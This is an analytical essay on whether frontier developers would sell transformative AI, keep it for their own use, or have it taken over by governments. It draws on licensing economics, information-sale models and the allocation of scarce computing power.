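# Whether transformative AI would be sold on a market, kept by its developer or taken over by a government

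## What it would mean for advanced AI to be sold, kept or taken over

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the best-known ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell the public access to most of their models, charging by the month or by the amount of text processed. Some writers argue that this arrangement would end if a developer built a far more capable system, either because the developer could earn more by using the system itself than by selling access to it, or because a government would take control of it.

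Forecasts of what AI will do to prices, jobs and company profits usually assume that the AI will be for sale. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that for Anthropic to be worth $965 billion, it would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40 to 50 per cent left after the direct costs of serving customers. That revenue would come from selling AI, whereas a company that kept its best model to itself might make as much money in some other line of business. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, an essay on the profit margins of AI companies, is more pessimistic about revenue. It argues that if progress slows, customers can switch easily, rivals can copy and intelligence becomes cheap, but it also assumes that developers are competing for customers. Jobs forecasts depend on AI being for sale too, since an employer can replace staff with an AI system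 only if someone will sell or rent it one. If nobody will, the threat to those jobs comes from whatever businesses the system's owner decides to enter.

### How developers sell frontier AI

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest generally available model for technical work, shows the usual ways of selling access to a model. Individuals and organisations can subscribe and use the model through Anthropic's apps. Programmers can buy API access, which is paid, metered use of a model that stays on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the model through their cloud services. Customers can also use products built on a model, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

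Metered access is sold by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. A job in which it reads 100,000 tokens of documents and writes a 10,000-token report costs $1.20. Faster output doubles the price, and a guarantee that the work runs on computers in the United States adds 10 per cent. Anthropic set the price on 9 November, 20 per cent below that of the previous version, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

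Selling access to AI models is now a large business. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from metered use and subscriptions in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. In 2023, its first year of commercial sales, it took in $41 million. Any extrapolation from this record therefore rests on about four years of sales, all of models well short of transformative AI. The sellers also have close ties to one another, since Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models.

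Some products give the buyer access to a model and some do not. A programmer using Claude Code tells the model what to do, while someone who buys a finished accounting program written by a model gets only the program. *More money with less risk*, an online post from the GPT-3.5-turbo era, recommends selling finished products, arguing that the owner of a "build-anything machine" would be foolish to rent it out cheaply instead of building things and selling them. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* makes a similar case for today's crowded market. A developer that sold only finished goods would be keeping its model in-house, however many customers it had, because it would use the model inside the company and sell no access to it.

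### Why access is different from the weights

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". A developer that sells access keeps the weights and charges customers to use the model.

A company that sells access to its AI keeps a good deal of power over how customers use it. By default, Anthropic stores what Fable customers send and receive for 30 days so that it can monitor for dangerous use. When its safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, a less capable model often answers instead, though researchers with a legitimate need can apply for looser restrictions. Anthropic can also cut off all customers, as happened in June 2026, when the earlier Fable 5 became unavailable until the company restored it.

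A buyer who held the weights could ignore all of this. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the research group fast.ai, calls the original model "vastly more powerful" than any supposedly safe service that a company could build on it. The essay warns that if only a few entrenched companies may hold the raw models, they will have an advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. A customer who buys access also pays for every use, at a price the seller can change, while a customer with the weights needs only computers to run the model and could become a competing seller. A rival that has only access can train its own model on the answers it buys, a practice known as distillation, but that takes work and may produce only an imperfect copy.

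### Transformative AI and AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Using the terms interchangeably is often harmless, but the difference matters here because the first definition concerns what a system can do and the second concerns what happens once people use it. A company could build an AGI and secretly use it only to trade shares, which would make the company rich without transforming the economy. Conversely, a collection of narrower systems might transform the economy even if none of them could do nearly all human cognitive work.

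Arguments about keeping or seizing AI start from its capability, which would tempt an owner to keep it or a government to seize it. How much the system affects the rest of society then depends partly on who can use it. A few writers have something stronger than AGI in mind. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the book-length *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to Kannegieter (2024), *Situational Awareness* predicts AGI as early as 2027 and treats the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, as a matter of the free world's survival.

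### Five possible outcomes

The summary "sold, kept or taken over" is too coarse for comparing what would happen to buyers, because AI can be sold in at least two quite different ways and a government can intervene without running anything.

| Outcome | Who decides how the model is used | What outsiders can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Open sale by competing firms | Several developers, each for its own model | Access to comparable models from rival sellers |
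| Sale by one dominant firm | One developer, well ahead of the rest | Access on that developer's terms |
| A model kept in-house | The developer | No access; at most, goods and services the developer makes with the model |
| Private sale under state permission | A private developer, within limits a government sets | Access, for the customers and uses the government allows |
| A state or multi-state project | One government or several acting together | Whatever the governments choose to release |

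Late 2026 looks most like the first row. According to Big Technology, there may be five, six or seven developers at the top, where people once expected one or two. But Anthropic has offered the strongest versions of its Mythos models only to chosen customers, which is restricted release, and the US government directed the June interruption to Fable 5, which puts that event in the fourth row. Models from the same company can also fall in different rows at the same time, for example if a developer sells last year's model to everyone and keeps this year's for its own research.

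The outcomes in these rows can also follow one another. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts the outcome in the fifth row. He expects the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and a coalition of democracies behind them. But he also expects private firms to develop civilian uses once the dangerous period has passed, as Boeing did when it built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. On this view, a takeover would delay the market for superintelligence, though it is unclear how long anyone hoping to buy access would have to wait.

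The fifth row doesn't require the state to own the companies either, because a project counts as a state project if the government directs the work. Aschenbrenner suggests that the government might deal with the developers much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or might form a joint venture with them and the cloud providers.

### Ownership, control and access

Talk of "capture" tends to confuse who owns the company with who controls what the model is used for and who may buy access. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes the same criticism of the word "nationalization", which strictly means a state taking ownership of a company or industry. The article suggests asking instead who holds the model, who can authorise its release and who has the final say over its use.

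*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes many separate ways a government could exert control over an AI developer. The government might put its own representatives on the developer's board or require approval for large training runs. It might also ask to see the developer's customer list, then ban certain buyers and, in the extreme case, make a public agency the only distributor. The paper calls the gradual use of such measures, while the companies stay in private hands, soft nationalisation.

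Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that access, ownership and control can change separately. When the company limited Mythos to selected customers, it decided who could buy the model, but its owners and its authority over the model stayed the same. Control has been shifting less visibly. The Cairo Review cites reports that executives at several AI companies now believe the government expects early access to their advanced models and regular consultation around major launches. If so, the state has gained some influence over release without buying a share or removing any customers.

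Finally, ownership can change hands while the other two stay the same. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, provides for a single special share, held by a company its co-founders organised. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, but no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. An investor could therefore own a valuable piece of Anthropic, have almost no say in what Claude does, and still pay the same $40 per million output tokens as everyone else.

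### The two capture arguments

With those distinctions in place, the case against a market for transformative AI divides into two arguments. The first is developer capture:

1. One developer gains a large lead over its rivals.
2. That developer earns more by using its model than by selling access to it.
3. No government intervenes to take control of the model or to make the developer share it.

If these premises all hold, the developer keeps the model in-house. The second premise gets most of the attention. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026) defends it with the example of financial trading, where a developer that sells access to its advantage is selling to competitors, and the advantage is worth less in total once two firms have it.

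The first premise matters just as much and is easy to leave out. Suppose one of six evenly matched developers stops selling. Even if it does very well, its former customers can buy from the other five, so advanced AI is still on the market. Buyers would lose access only if the developer that stopped selling had a lead the others could not close, or if all six had some reason to stop selling together.

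The second argument is state capture:

1. A government comes to believe that its security depends on who has the model.
2. It has the power to take control, in law and in practice.
3. It prefers control to buying what it needs as a customer.

The conclusion is that the government decides who uses the model, either through a project of its own or by setting the terms on which private firms may sell. Aschenbrenner spends most of his chapter defending the first and third premises, that a lead of months could decide a war and that a start-up cannot protect its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. Cheng and Katzke accept much of the first premise but doubt that the US government would want outright ownership, because lesser controls would probably achieve its aims with fewer drawbacks. They and Aschenbrenner disagree mostly about which of the last two rows of the table to expect.

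Each argument needs all of its premises to be true, so both are harder to establish than they sound. Someone who gives each of three premises a 70 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 34 per cent chance of being true by that route. The arguments also conflict. Developer capture needs governments to stay out, but a lead large enough to make selling pointless would probably alarm a defence ministry. Even if both arguments fail, competing firms might not sell transformative AI to anyone who wants to buy it, because a single seller could still dominate the market. The following sections test each premise in turn.

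## When a developer earns more by using a model than by selling it

A developer looking for profit would keep its model in-house only if using the model earned more than selling access to it. Which earns more depends on the industry and on how the developer charges for access. A developer that uses its own model gets everything the model produces, rather than only what customers agree to pay. But some customers can make things with the model that the developer can't, and a developer that charges in the right way can take most of what those customers gain.

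### The build-anything machine

*More money with less risk*, the post that imagines a "build-anything machine", starts by comparing the price of code written by a programmer and by a model. A fast programmer who costs $100 an hour and writes 400 working lines in an eight-hour day costs $2 a line. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo cost about $0.00002 a line, or 100,000 times less. (At Fable 5.2's $40 per million tokens, a ten-token line costs $0.0004, still 5,000 times less than the programmer, counting only the tokens in the code itself.) The post concedes that GPT-3.5's code was less reliable than a professional's. But once a model overcomes that problem, its owner would have little reason to keep selling code for a tiny fraction of what programmers charge. The owner could instead run a software company, undercut its competitors, and then compete with Adobe, Salesforce and Google Search.

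The post applies the same reasoning to other industries. It argues that a drug would earn more than an AI that designs drugs, and that more people want to buy a house than a house-building robot. According to the post, selling access will also inspire copycats and may make the seller liable for whatever customers do with the machine.

However, the number of buyers is a poor guide to profit, since a builder who expects to put up a thousand houses will pay for the savings on all of them. Sellers face liability too, as a company does for the side effects of a drug it sells. And the low price of GPT-3.5's code doesn't show what a better machine would sell for. A company that owned the only machine able to replace programmers could charge software companies close to the $2 a line it saved them.

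The trading example in Abramovitch's *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* is harder to dismiss. Suppose a model reads earnings reports better than anything else available. A firm that has the model to itself can buy underpriced shares before the price corrects. If a second firm gets the model, both rush to buy the same shares and the price corrects sooner. Abramovitch claims that the total value of such an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Then an edge worth $100 million to one firm is worth $50 million in total to two firms, or $25 million each. A developer that traded on the edge and also sold it to one other firm could charge that firm at most $25 million, so it would make at most $50 million instead of $100 million.

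Economists use the term "rent dissipation" for the fall in an owner's profit when others obtain the same advantage. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, weigh it against the revenue effect, the money the owner collects from buyers of the technology. An owner should sell when the revenue is larger than the dissipation. Under Abramovitch's rule, dissipation easily exceeds revenue, but the essay doesn't derive the rule, and other markets may behave quite differently.

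Trading may also be too small to replace sales of access. By Abramovitch's figures, the trading industry earns about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue. PitchBook's calculation implies that Anthropic would need $138 billion to $225 billion a year, after the direct costs of serving customers, to justify its valuation. To earn that much from trading alone, Anthropic would have to take at least two thirds of the industry's revenue, and possibly more than all of it.

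The evidence that developers are moving from selling their models toward using them themselves is weak. Abramovitch mentions that developers use new models internally for longer before release, that Anthropic bought the biotechnology company Coefficient Bio, and that the AI company SSI is rumoured to be trading. Asked in the comments for the source of the rumour, Abramovitch linked to a social media post and said the rumour was common. The essay also mentions that AI companies are working with trading firms, but that sounds more like selling to those firms than competing with them.

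### A worked example with two firms

A small example shows when rent dissipation outweighs the revenue from a sale. Suppose an AI developer has moved into an industry where it competes with one other firm making the same product. The price in dollars is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units the two firms make. Each firm chooses its own output, knowing that every extra unit lowers the price for both (Cournot competition). The developer's AI cuts its cost to $10 a unit, while the rival, without the AI, has a cost of $40.

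Each firm expands until one more unit would no longer add to its profit. A firm with unit cost c, facing a competitor with unit cost d, reaches that point at an output of (100 − 2c + d)/3. The developer makes (100 − 20 + 40)/3 = 40 units and the rival makes (100 − 80 + 10)/3 = 10. With 50 units on the market, the price is $50. The developer earns $40 on each of its 40 units, or $1,600, and the rival earns $10 on each of its 10 units, or $100.

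Suppose the developer licenses the AI to the rival for a fixed fee. Both firms then have a cost of $10 per unit, each makes 30 units, and the price falls to $40. Each earns $900 before the fee. The rival would have earned $100 without the AI, so it will pay up to $800 for it. If the developer charges the full $800, it earns $1,700, compared with $1,600 from keeping the AI to itself. Arora and Fosfuri call the $700 drop in the developer's own profit "rent dissipation" and the $800 fee the "revenue effect".

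The result changes if the rival is less efficient. If the rival's cost is $55 per unit, it produces nothing, and the developer sells 45 units at $55 and earns $2,025, the same as a monopolist. If the developer licensed the AI, each firm would again earn $900, and the rival would pay its full $900 for the license because it would earn nothing without it. The developer would then earn $1,800, which is less than it earns by keeping the AI. Keeping and licensing both earn $1,764 when the rival's cost is $46, and above that cost the developer does better to keep the AI.

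So a developer in this market would sell a moderate advantage but keep an overwhelming one. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *On the Licensing of Innovations*, found the same pattern more generally in a model of two firms and fixed fees. Firms don't license major innovations, though equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones. Transformative AI would presumably count as major. If developers could only charge fixed fees, this result would support the argument that a developer would keep a build-anything machine.

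But developers mostly charge for use. In the earlier example, the rival had a cost of $40. If the developer lets it use the AI for $30 per unit of output, the rival's own cost falls to $10, but the charge brings the total back to $40. The rival therefore still makes 10 units, the developer still makes 40, and the price stays at $50. The developer still earns $1,600 from its own product and collects another $300 from the rival, for a total of $1,900.

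| Rival's unit cost without the AI | Developer keeps the AI | Developer licenses it for the highest fixed fee | Developer charges the rival its full saving on each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $1,600 | $1,700 | $1,900 |
| $46 | $1,764 | $1,764 | $1,980 |
| $55 | $2,025 | $1,800 | $2,025 |

The metered charge earns the developer more than keeping the AI whenever the rival would have made anything without it. The two options tie only at $55, because the rival then buys nothing. Wang (1998), in *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model*, explains that when the innovation isn't big enough to drive the rival out, a charge per unit can do better than a fixed fee because it preserves the owner's cost advantage, while a fixed fee lets the two firms compete on equal terms.

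Bargaining also matters less when the sale is metered. The developer gets the full $800 fixed fee only if it can take the rival's entire gain. If the rival negotiated to keep a quarter of that gain, the developer would get $600 and be better off keeping the AI. With metering, any charge above about $17 a unit earns the developer more than keeping the AI would.

Wang's result doesn't always hold. *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly with increasing marginal costs* considers firms for which each extra unit costs more to make than the last. When that cost rises steeply, the owner prefers a charge per unit only for small innovations and a fixed fee for large ones. A developer selling to factories already near capacity might be in that position.

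Charging per token differs from charging per unit of the customer's product when the customer's use of the model doesn't grow with its sales. A company that uses a model to answer every customer's call buys more tokens as it grows, so the token price works much like the $30 charge. But a drug company that uses a model to design one molecule pays for the tokens once, however many pills it later sells. To collect anything close to the drug's value, the developer would need a share of the sales or a much higher token price for drug design than for other work.

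The example also shows that a sale might do little for the public. Under the metered charge, consumers pay $50, the same as if the developer had kept the AI, while the rival still earns $100 and the developer collects the whole gain. A fixed fee would have lowered the price to $40. Whether a market for transformative AI spreads its benefits therefore depends partly on how the developer charges, as well as on whether it sells.

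### Selling information to competitors

The two-firm example treats AI as a way of cutting costs, but a trading model produces information, which can leak. When well-informed traders buy a share, its price rises, and everyone else can learn something from the rise.

*Direct and Indirect Sale of Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1990) studies a monopolist with private information about a financial market. The monopolist can sell some version of the information directly to traders, who then trade as they like, or sell it indirectly by setting up a fund that trades on the information and selling shares in the fund. When traders are identical and pay a constant price per share, direct sale captures more of what buyers would pay, but the fund gives the monopolist more control over how the information is used. Which method earns more then depends on how much of the information the market price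 reveals. If the monopolist can use more general pricing schemes, the fund always earns more, though this may not hold when traders have different private information and there are several risky assets.

A developer with a very good trading model would have much the same choice between selling access and opening a fund while keeping the model in-house. Admati and Pfleiderer compare two ways of selling, though, and neither is the same as trading with the developer's own money. A developer might need outside investors if it spends its cash on computers and research, but might not want them if it has plenty of capital.

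*Information Sale and Competition*, by Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, studies companies that compete in a product market. Each has its own rough forecast of demand, and a monopolist sells another forecast. The monopolist decides how many companies may buy it and can make it less accurate. If the companies compete on price, the monopolist earns the most by selling its most accurate forecast to all of them. This is because each company wants to set its price in line with the others, so the forecast becomes more useful to each buyer as more companies buy it.

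Competition in quantities can reverse this. Companies with the same forecast all expand at the same time, which pushes down the price just when they hoped to profit. Bimpikis and colleagues measure this conflict with a number, β, which is zero when the companies don't affect one another and becomes more negative as their products become more alike. They find that the monopolist should restrict or degrade its forecast only if

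β < −(1 + κ<sub>z</sub>/κ<sub>x</sub>),

where κ<sub>z</sub> is the precision of the monopolist's forecast and κ<sub>x</sub> is the precision of each company's own.

If the monopolist's forecast is twice as precise as the companies' own, the threshold is −3. At β = −5, the monopolist could sell the full forecast to 60 per cent of the companies, or sell every company a forecast that is a third as precise. Either plan earns about 7 per cent more than selling the full forecast to everyone. At β = −20, where the products are almost identical, limiting the buyers or the precision more than doubles the profit. Even then, the monopolist earns only about 4 per cent of what it would make from companies that didn't compete.

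Contrary to the usual argument for keeping a model, a bigger information lead raises κ<sub>z</sub>, which moves the threshold further from zero and makes full sale to everyone optimal in more markets. But if companies can learn from watching their competitors, they will pay less for the forecast, and the monopolist has reason to degrade it in markets where it would otherwise sell the best version. When companies have different production costs, the most efficient ones get the most accurate forecasts, and the least efficient may get none.

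These results concern only restricted release, because Bimpikis and colleagues assume that the monopolist can't use the forecast itself. They also assume that it has no competitors. Still, judging by their results, trading looks like one of the areas where an owner that could use its information would be most tempted to do so, because traders with the same information reduce one another's profits and market prices reveal what they know.

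### Selling to customers while competing with them

A developer can also choose a middle course between selling freely and refusing to sell, by giving its competitors worse service. Vertical foreclosure is when a supplier denies an input to customers it also competes with, or makes that input worse. Anthropic already has the opportunity to do this, because it sells Claude Code and also sells model access to the makers of other coding tools, such as Cursor.

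Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a single developer that supplies several application companies and has an application of its own. The developer sets a price for access and chooses how good a service each application gets, where better service might mean faster answers or longer inputs. Consumers then choose among the applications according to price and quality. In equilibrium, the gap between the service the developer gives itself and the service it gives its rivals is

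(1/γ) × {αm s<sub>U</sub>[(1 − s<sub>U</sub>) + s] − pρη/q}.

The first part inside the curly brackets is what the developer gains by drawing users to its own application. It grows with α, the importance of the AI service to an application's quality, and with m, the developer's profit margin on its own application. The developer's application has market share s<sub>U</sub>, and each rival has market share s. The second part is the access revenue that the developer loses when poor service drives rivals away. It depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival becomes a customer, how strongly that probability responds to the quality of service (η), and the quality q that rivals receive. Outside the brackets, γ measures how quickly better service becomes expensive to provide.

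A high access price therefore gives customers some protection, because a developer that earns a lot from each of them has more to lose by driving them away. Besanson uses this to explain why Anthropic has little reason to favour its consumer app, since about 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses and API access. The temptation is stronger in coding tools, although in April 2026 Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic was giving Claude Code better service. Some developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 was getting worse and suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and an ordinary shortage of computing power could have looked the same from outside.

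Besanson also considers a developer that withholds its best model from most customers. The developer gains more when the capability gap between that model and the one other customers get is larger, and when a larger share of customers is left out. In Besanson's analysis, the advantage lasts as long as the developer withholds the better system, provided no other developer catches up.

Besanson's reasoning is more useful than the estimates, which put Google's service gap at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 and OpenAI's at 0.20. Besanson describes both as illustrations, but with the inputs listed for Google, the formula can't give a gap of more than about 0.05, whatever the market shares are, so neither estimate is reliable. The assumption of a single supplier also matters, because an application company that can send its requests to another developer's model has much less to fear from bad service.

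A developer could also merge with a customer. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this over two periods in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In the first, a developer supplies one company, which adapts the AI to its own application and gets better at doing so as people use it. In the second, another developer enters with a competing model. If the first developer and the company merge, the merged firm pays no access fee, so it invests more in adapting the AI. But Xu and colleagues assume that the merged firm must keep using its own model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

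Merging is more profitable when experience with one model is valuable and doesn't carry over to others. When experience matters little, the two companies can make less profit merged than apart. With the paper's illustrative values and no benefit from experience, their total profit is about 43 apart and 31 merged, because the merged firm gives up the newcomer's model. In an extension that lets the merged firm use that model for some of its work, it does so whenever that is more profitable.

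Xu and colleagues treat the two developers' models as about equally capable, so their warning about merging fits today's market better than a market in which one developer is far ahead. That developer would give up very little by using only its own model. The paper also allows only two levels of access fee and assumes that the application company plans its adaptation work one period at a time. The point at which merging starts to pay could move if fees were set freely or the company looked ahead.

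### What the developer lacks

The two-firm example assumed that the developer could make the product as cheaply as an established firm with the same AI, and could sell as much as it liked. A real developer entering medicine or manufacturing would have no factory, few of the necessary licences and no existing customers. Economists call such things complementary assets, meaning the things a company needs, besides an invention, to make money from it.

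A commenter on *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* objects by asking why the owners of shopping centres lease space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. A landlord can earn a good return on a scarce location and leave the tenant to manage the staff and stock and bear the risk of choosing clothes that don't sell. A developer could rent out a scarce model for the same reason. The commenter adds that the comparison might fail, because companies that rent AI may have no advantage that the developer couldn't copy. A clothes shop knows things about clothes that its landlord doesn't, but it is less clear what a trading firm would know that a developer with a much better model couldn't learn.

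The two-firm example can take account of this. Suppose that the developer, lacking factories and experience, has a cost of $40 a unit even with its AI. The established firm also has a cost of $40, but could reach $10 with the AI. If the developer keeps the AI and competes, each firm earns $400. If it sells the AI for a fixed fee, the established firm earns $1,600 before the fee, so it will pay up to $1,200 for the improvement. The developer also earns $100 from its own small output, for a total of up to $1,300, more than three times what it would earn by keeping the AI.

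Developers that don't make the product themselves have even less reason not to sell. Arora and Fosfuri find that, other things being equal, research laboratories license more than large producers do, because they have no profits in the product market to lose. *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (1986) considers an inventor who sells to an industry without competing in it. The inventor earns more from a fixed fee than from a charge per unit. The inventor sells to more than one producer unless the invention is drastic, meaning large enough to drive out producers without it, and even then still sells to one.

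Large producers have also licensed technology to firms that might compete with them. Texas Instruments earned more than $1.8 billion in royalties from 1986 to 1993, about as much as its total net income in those years. Union Carbide widely licensed its process for making plastics, though critics complained that this reduced profits for the whole industry, including Union Carbide. Arora and Fosfuri note that companies can rarely expand production quickly, so licensing lets an owner exploit an invention sooner. This speed would matter even more for a technology with uses in every industry at once.

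AGI would weaken some of these objections. Another commenter on Abramovitch's essay doubts that people who run AI companies have the skills to manage a pharmaceutical laboratory, but a system that could do nearly all cognitive work could presumably do most of the managing. It still couldn't grant itself a medical licence, produce twenty years of a hospital's patient records, or have a factory ready within days.

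In the last version of the example, the developer could get what it lacks by buying the established firm, which would otherwise earn $400. Combining that firm's factory with the AI would create a monopoly earning $2,025, so the purchase would earn the developer more than selling access if it cost less than $725. But the firm's owners would probably demand more than $400, and a competition authority might object to the monopoly. Even a very rich developer couldn't do this in every industry at once, so it would have to choose where to begin.

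Trading is the most natural choice for a developer using its own model. It needs capital, market data and permission to trade, but no factories and hardly any customers, and an edge loses value quickly when others get it. Software is the next most natural choice. The commenter who doubted that AI companies could run drug firms expects them to take over software businesses first, because they already have the right expertise and can easily hire more. According to the same comment, IBM's shares plunged in February after Anthropic hinted at an interest in converting programs written in COBOL, a decades-old programming language. But a company that stores its sales records in Salesforce won't necessarily move them to a better program.

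In hospitals, construction and most manufacturing, a developer would earn more by selling its model than by using it. The AI would supply only part of what these businesses need, and existing firms would still hold the buildings, equipment and legal permissions. The same is probably true of legal services wherever the law requires a licensed human to sign the work. Drug development is a mixed case. A developer could use its model to design a molecule, then sell the rights to a pharmaceutical company with the staff and factories to test and make it. The developer would keep the model in-house but still share the profits with a customer.

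A developer that sold its model but wanted to reserve financial trading for itself would have trouble enforcing that limit, because a model that can draft a hospital's letters can also read earnings reports. Anthropic could extend its screening of biology and cybersecurity requests to finance, but ordinary accounting questions look a lot like the first questions a trader would ask when developing a strategy, and trading firms would have a strong incentive to disguise their requests. If the screening failed, the developer would have to either accept some competition in trading or sell everyone a weaker model. Selling a weaker model would protect its trading profits, but hospitals and manufacturers would pay less for it.

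## How scarce computing power is divided between customers and research

Developers have limited computing power, so the more they use to serve customers, the less they have for their own work. A chip being used to answer a customer's question can't at the same time train the next model or run the developer's own AI researchers. Economists call what the chip would earn in its best alternative use the opportunity cost of serving the customer.

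In *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an April 2026 Stratechery essay, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that opportunity cost is what now constrains AI companies. A widget factory has to buy more raw material for each extra widget, so it won't accept a price below the cost of that material. An AI company buys no raw material, and its electricity costs a fraction of what its chips do. Once it has the chips, it will keep them running and only has to decide what to run on them.

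Thompson's main example is Microsoft, whose cloud business, Azure, had just grown less than investors expected even though customers wanted more. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that new chips went first to Microsoft's own products, such as the office assistant M365 Copilot and the coding tool GitHub Copilot, then to research and development, and that Azure got the rest. She said Azure would have grown by over 40 per cent if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous two quarters. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that the company's own products have higher margins and bring in more from each customer over time.

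Microsoft was still selling AI, since people who pay for Copilot are customers too. But they buy a finished assistant, while Azure's customers rent computers and models to build their own products. The shortage therefore fell on the outsiders who wanted to decide for themselves what to do with AI. Buyers of API access could end up in the same position, even if the developer doesn't intend to harm them, because its own coding tool earns more per chip than theirs do.

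### Dividing a fixed supply

A developer with a fixed supply of computing power does best when the last unit used for research is worth as much as the last unit sold to customers. If the research unit were worth more, the developer would gain by moving computing power from customers to research until the two values were equal. The values eventually meet because the developer serves the best-paying customers and runs the most promising experiments first, so each extra unit in either use is worth less than the one before.

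Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, sells x of them to customers and uses y for research. The last unit sold is worth 12 − 0.1x dollars to customers, who pay what it is worth to them, and the last unit used for research is worth 8 − 0.1y dollars. With x + y = 100, these values are equal when customers get 70 units and research gets 30. The last unit is then worth $5 in either use.

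Suppose the developer's AI researchers improve, raising the value of the first unit of research from $8 to $18. The last unit is now worth $10 in either use when customers get 20 units and research gets 80. Customers lose most of their access, and anyone who would pay more than $5 but less than $10 gets nothing. The developer stops selling only when the first unit of research is worth $22, because then even the hundredth is worth $12, as much as the keenest customer would pay for the first unit.

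| Case | Units for customers | Units for research | Value of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research value starts at $8 | 70 | 30 | $5 |
| Research value starts at $18 | 20 | 80 | $10 |
| Research value starts at $22 | 0 | 100 | $12 |
| Research at $18, with 200 units to divide | 70 | 130 | $5 |
| Research at $18, customer value starting at $22 | 70 | 30 | $15 |

So better AI researchers would first make access more expensive and harder to get, and would end it only if they kept improving. A developer with no competitors that charged everyone the same price would sell less at every stage, because each extra sale would lower the price of all the others. It would sell about 47 units at $7.33 in the first case and 13 units at $10.67 in the second, but it too would stop selling at $22.

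The last two rows of the table show why customers might keep their access. If the developer doubles its supply of chips while its AI researchers improve, customers get their 70 units back at the old price. A model that is better at research is also probably better at customers' work. If the value of both uses rises by $10, the split stays at 70 and 30 while the price triples. Research would push customers out only if its value grew faster than both the supply of chips and the value of everything else the model can do.

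The result also depends on how quickly a developer runs out of useful research. The example assumes that the hundredth unit of research is worth about $10 less than the first. If every unit were worth the same, the developer would stop selling to customers as soon as that value reached $12, and it wouldn't resume even if it bought more chips. An AI research team that always had another good experiment to run would therefore be much worse for customers than one that was very productive but eventually ran out of good experiments.

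The $5 and $10 are prices for computing power, but customers pay by the token, so these effects may not show up in the prices they pay. If engineers get three times as many tokens from each chip, the token price can fall while an hour on the chip becomes more expensive. Anthropic's 20 per cent price cut in November 2026 is therefore compatible with a severe shortage of chips.

Some customers would also lose access before others. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no extra revenue by using the model more, and a free user may bring in none at all. Thompson suggests that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies partly for this reason, since it was already short of computing power for its existing models. He also describes ChatGPT's huge consumer audience as an opportunity cost for OpenAI, which will be tempted to move the chips serving those users to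 businesses that pay for AI agents.

### How developers divide their computing power now

The available figures show developers giving customers a growing share of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. For 2024, Epoch AI relies on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on other research computing and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models, mostly for customers).

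Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and kept 40 per cent of its $4.5 billion revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. From these reports, Epoch AI estimates that inference cost the other 60 per cent, or about $2.7 billion.

| Developer and year | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 69% |
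| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

Research at OpenAI didn't shrink when its share of computing power fell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the company's cloud computing bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, so half of the 2025 bill is more than the entire 2024 bill. This resembles the fourth row of the earlier table, where a larger supply lets a developer do more research without taking computing power from customers.

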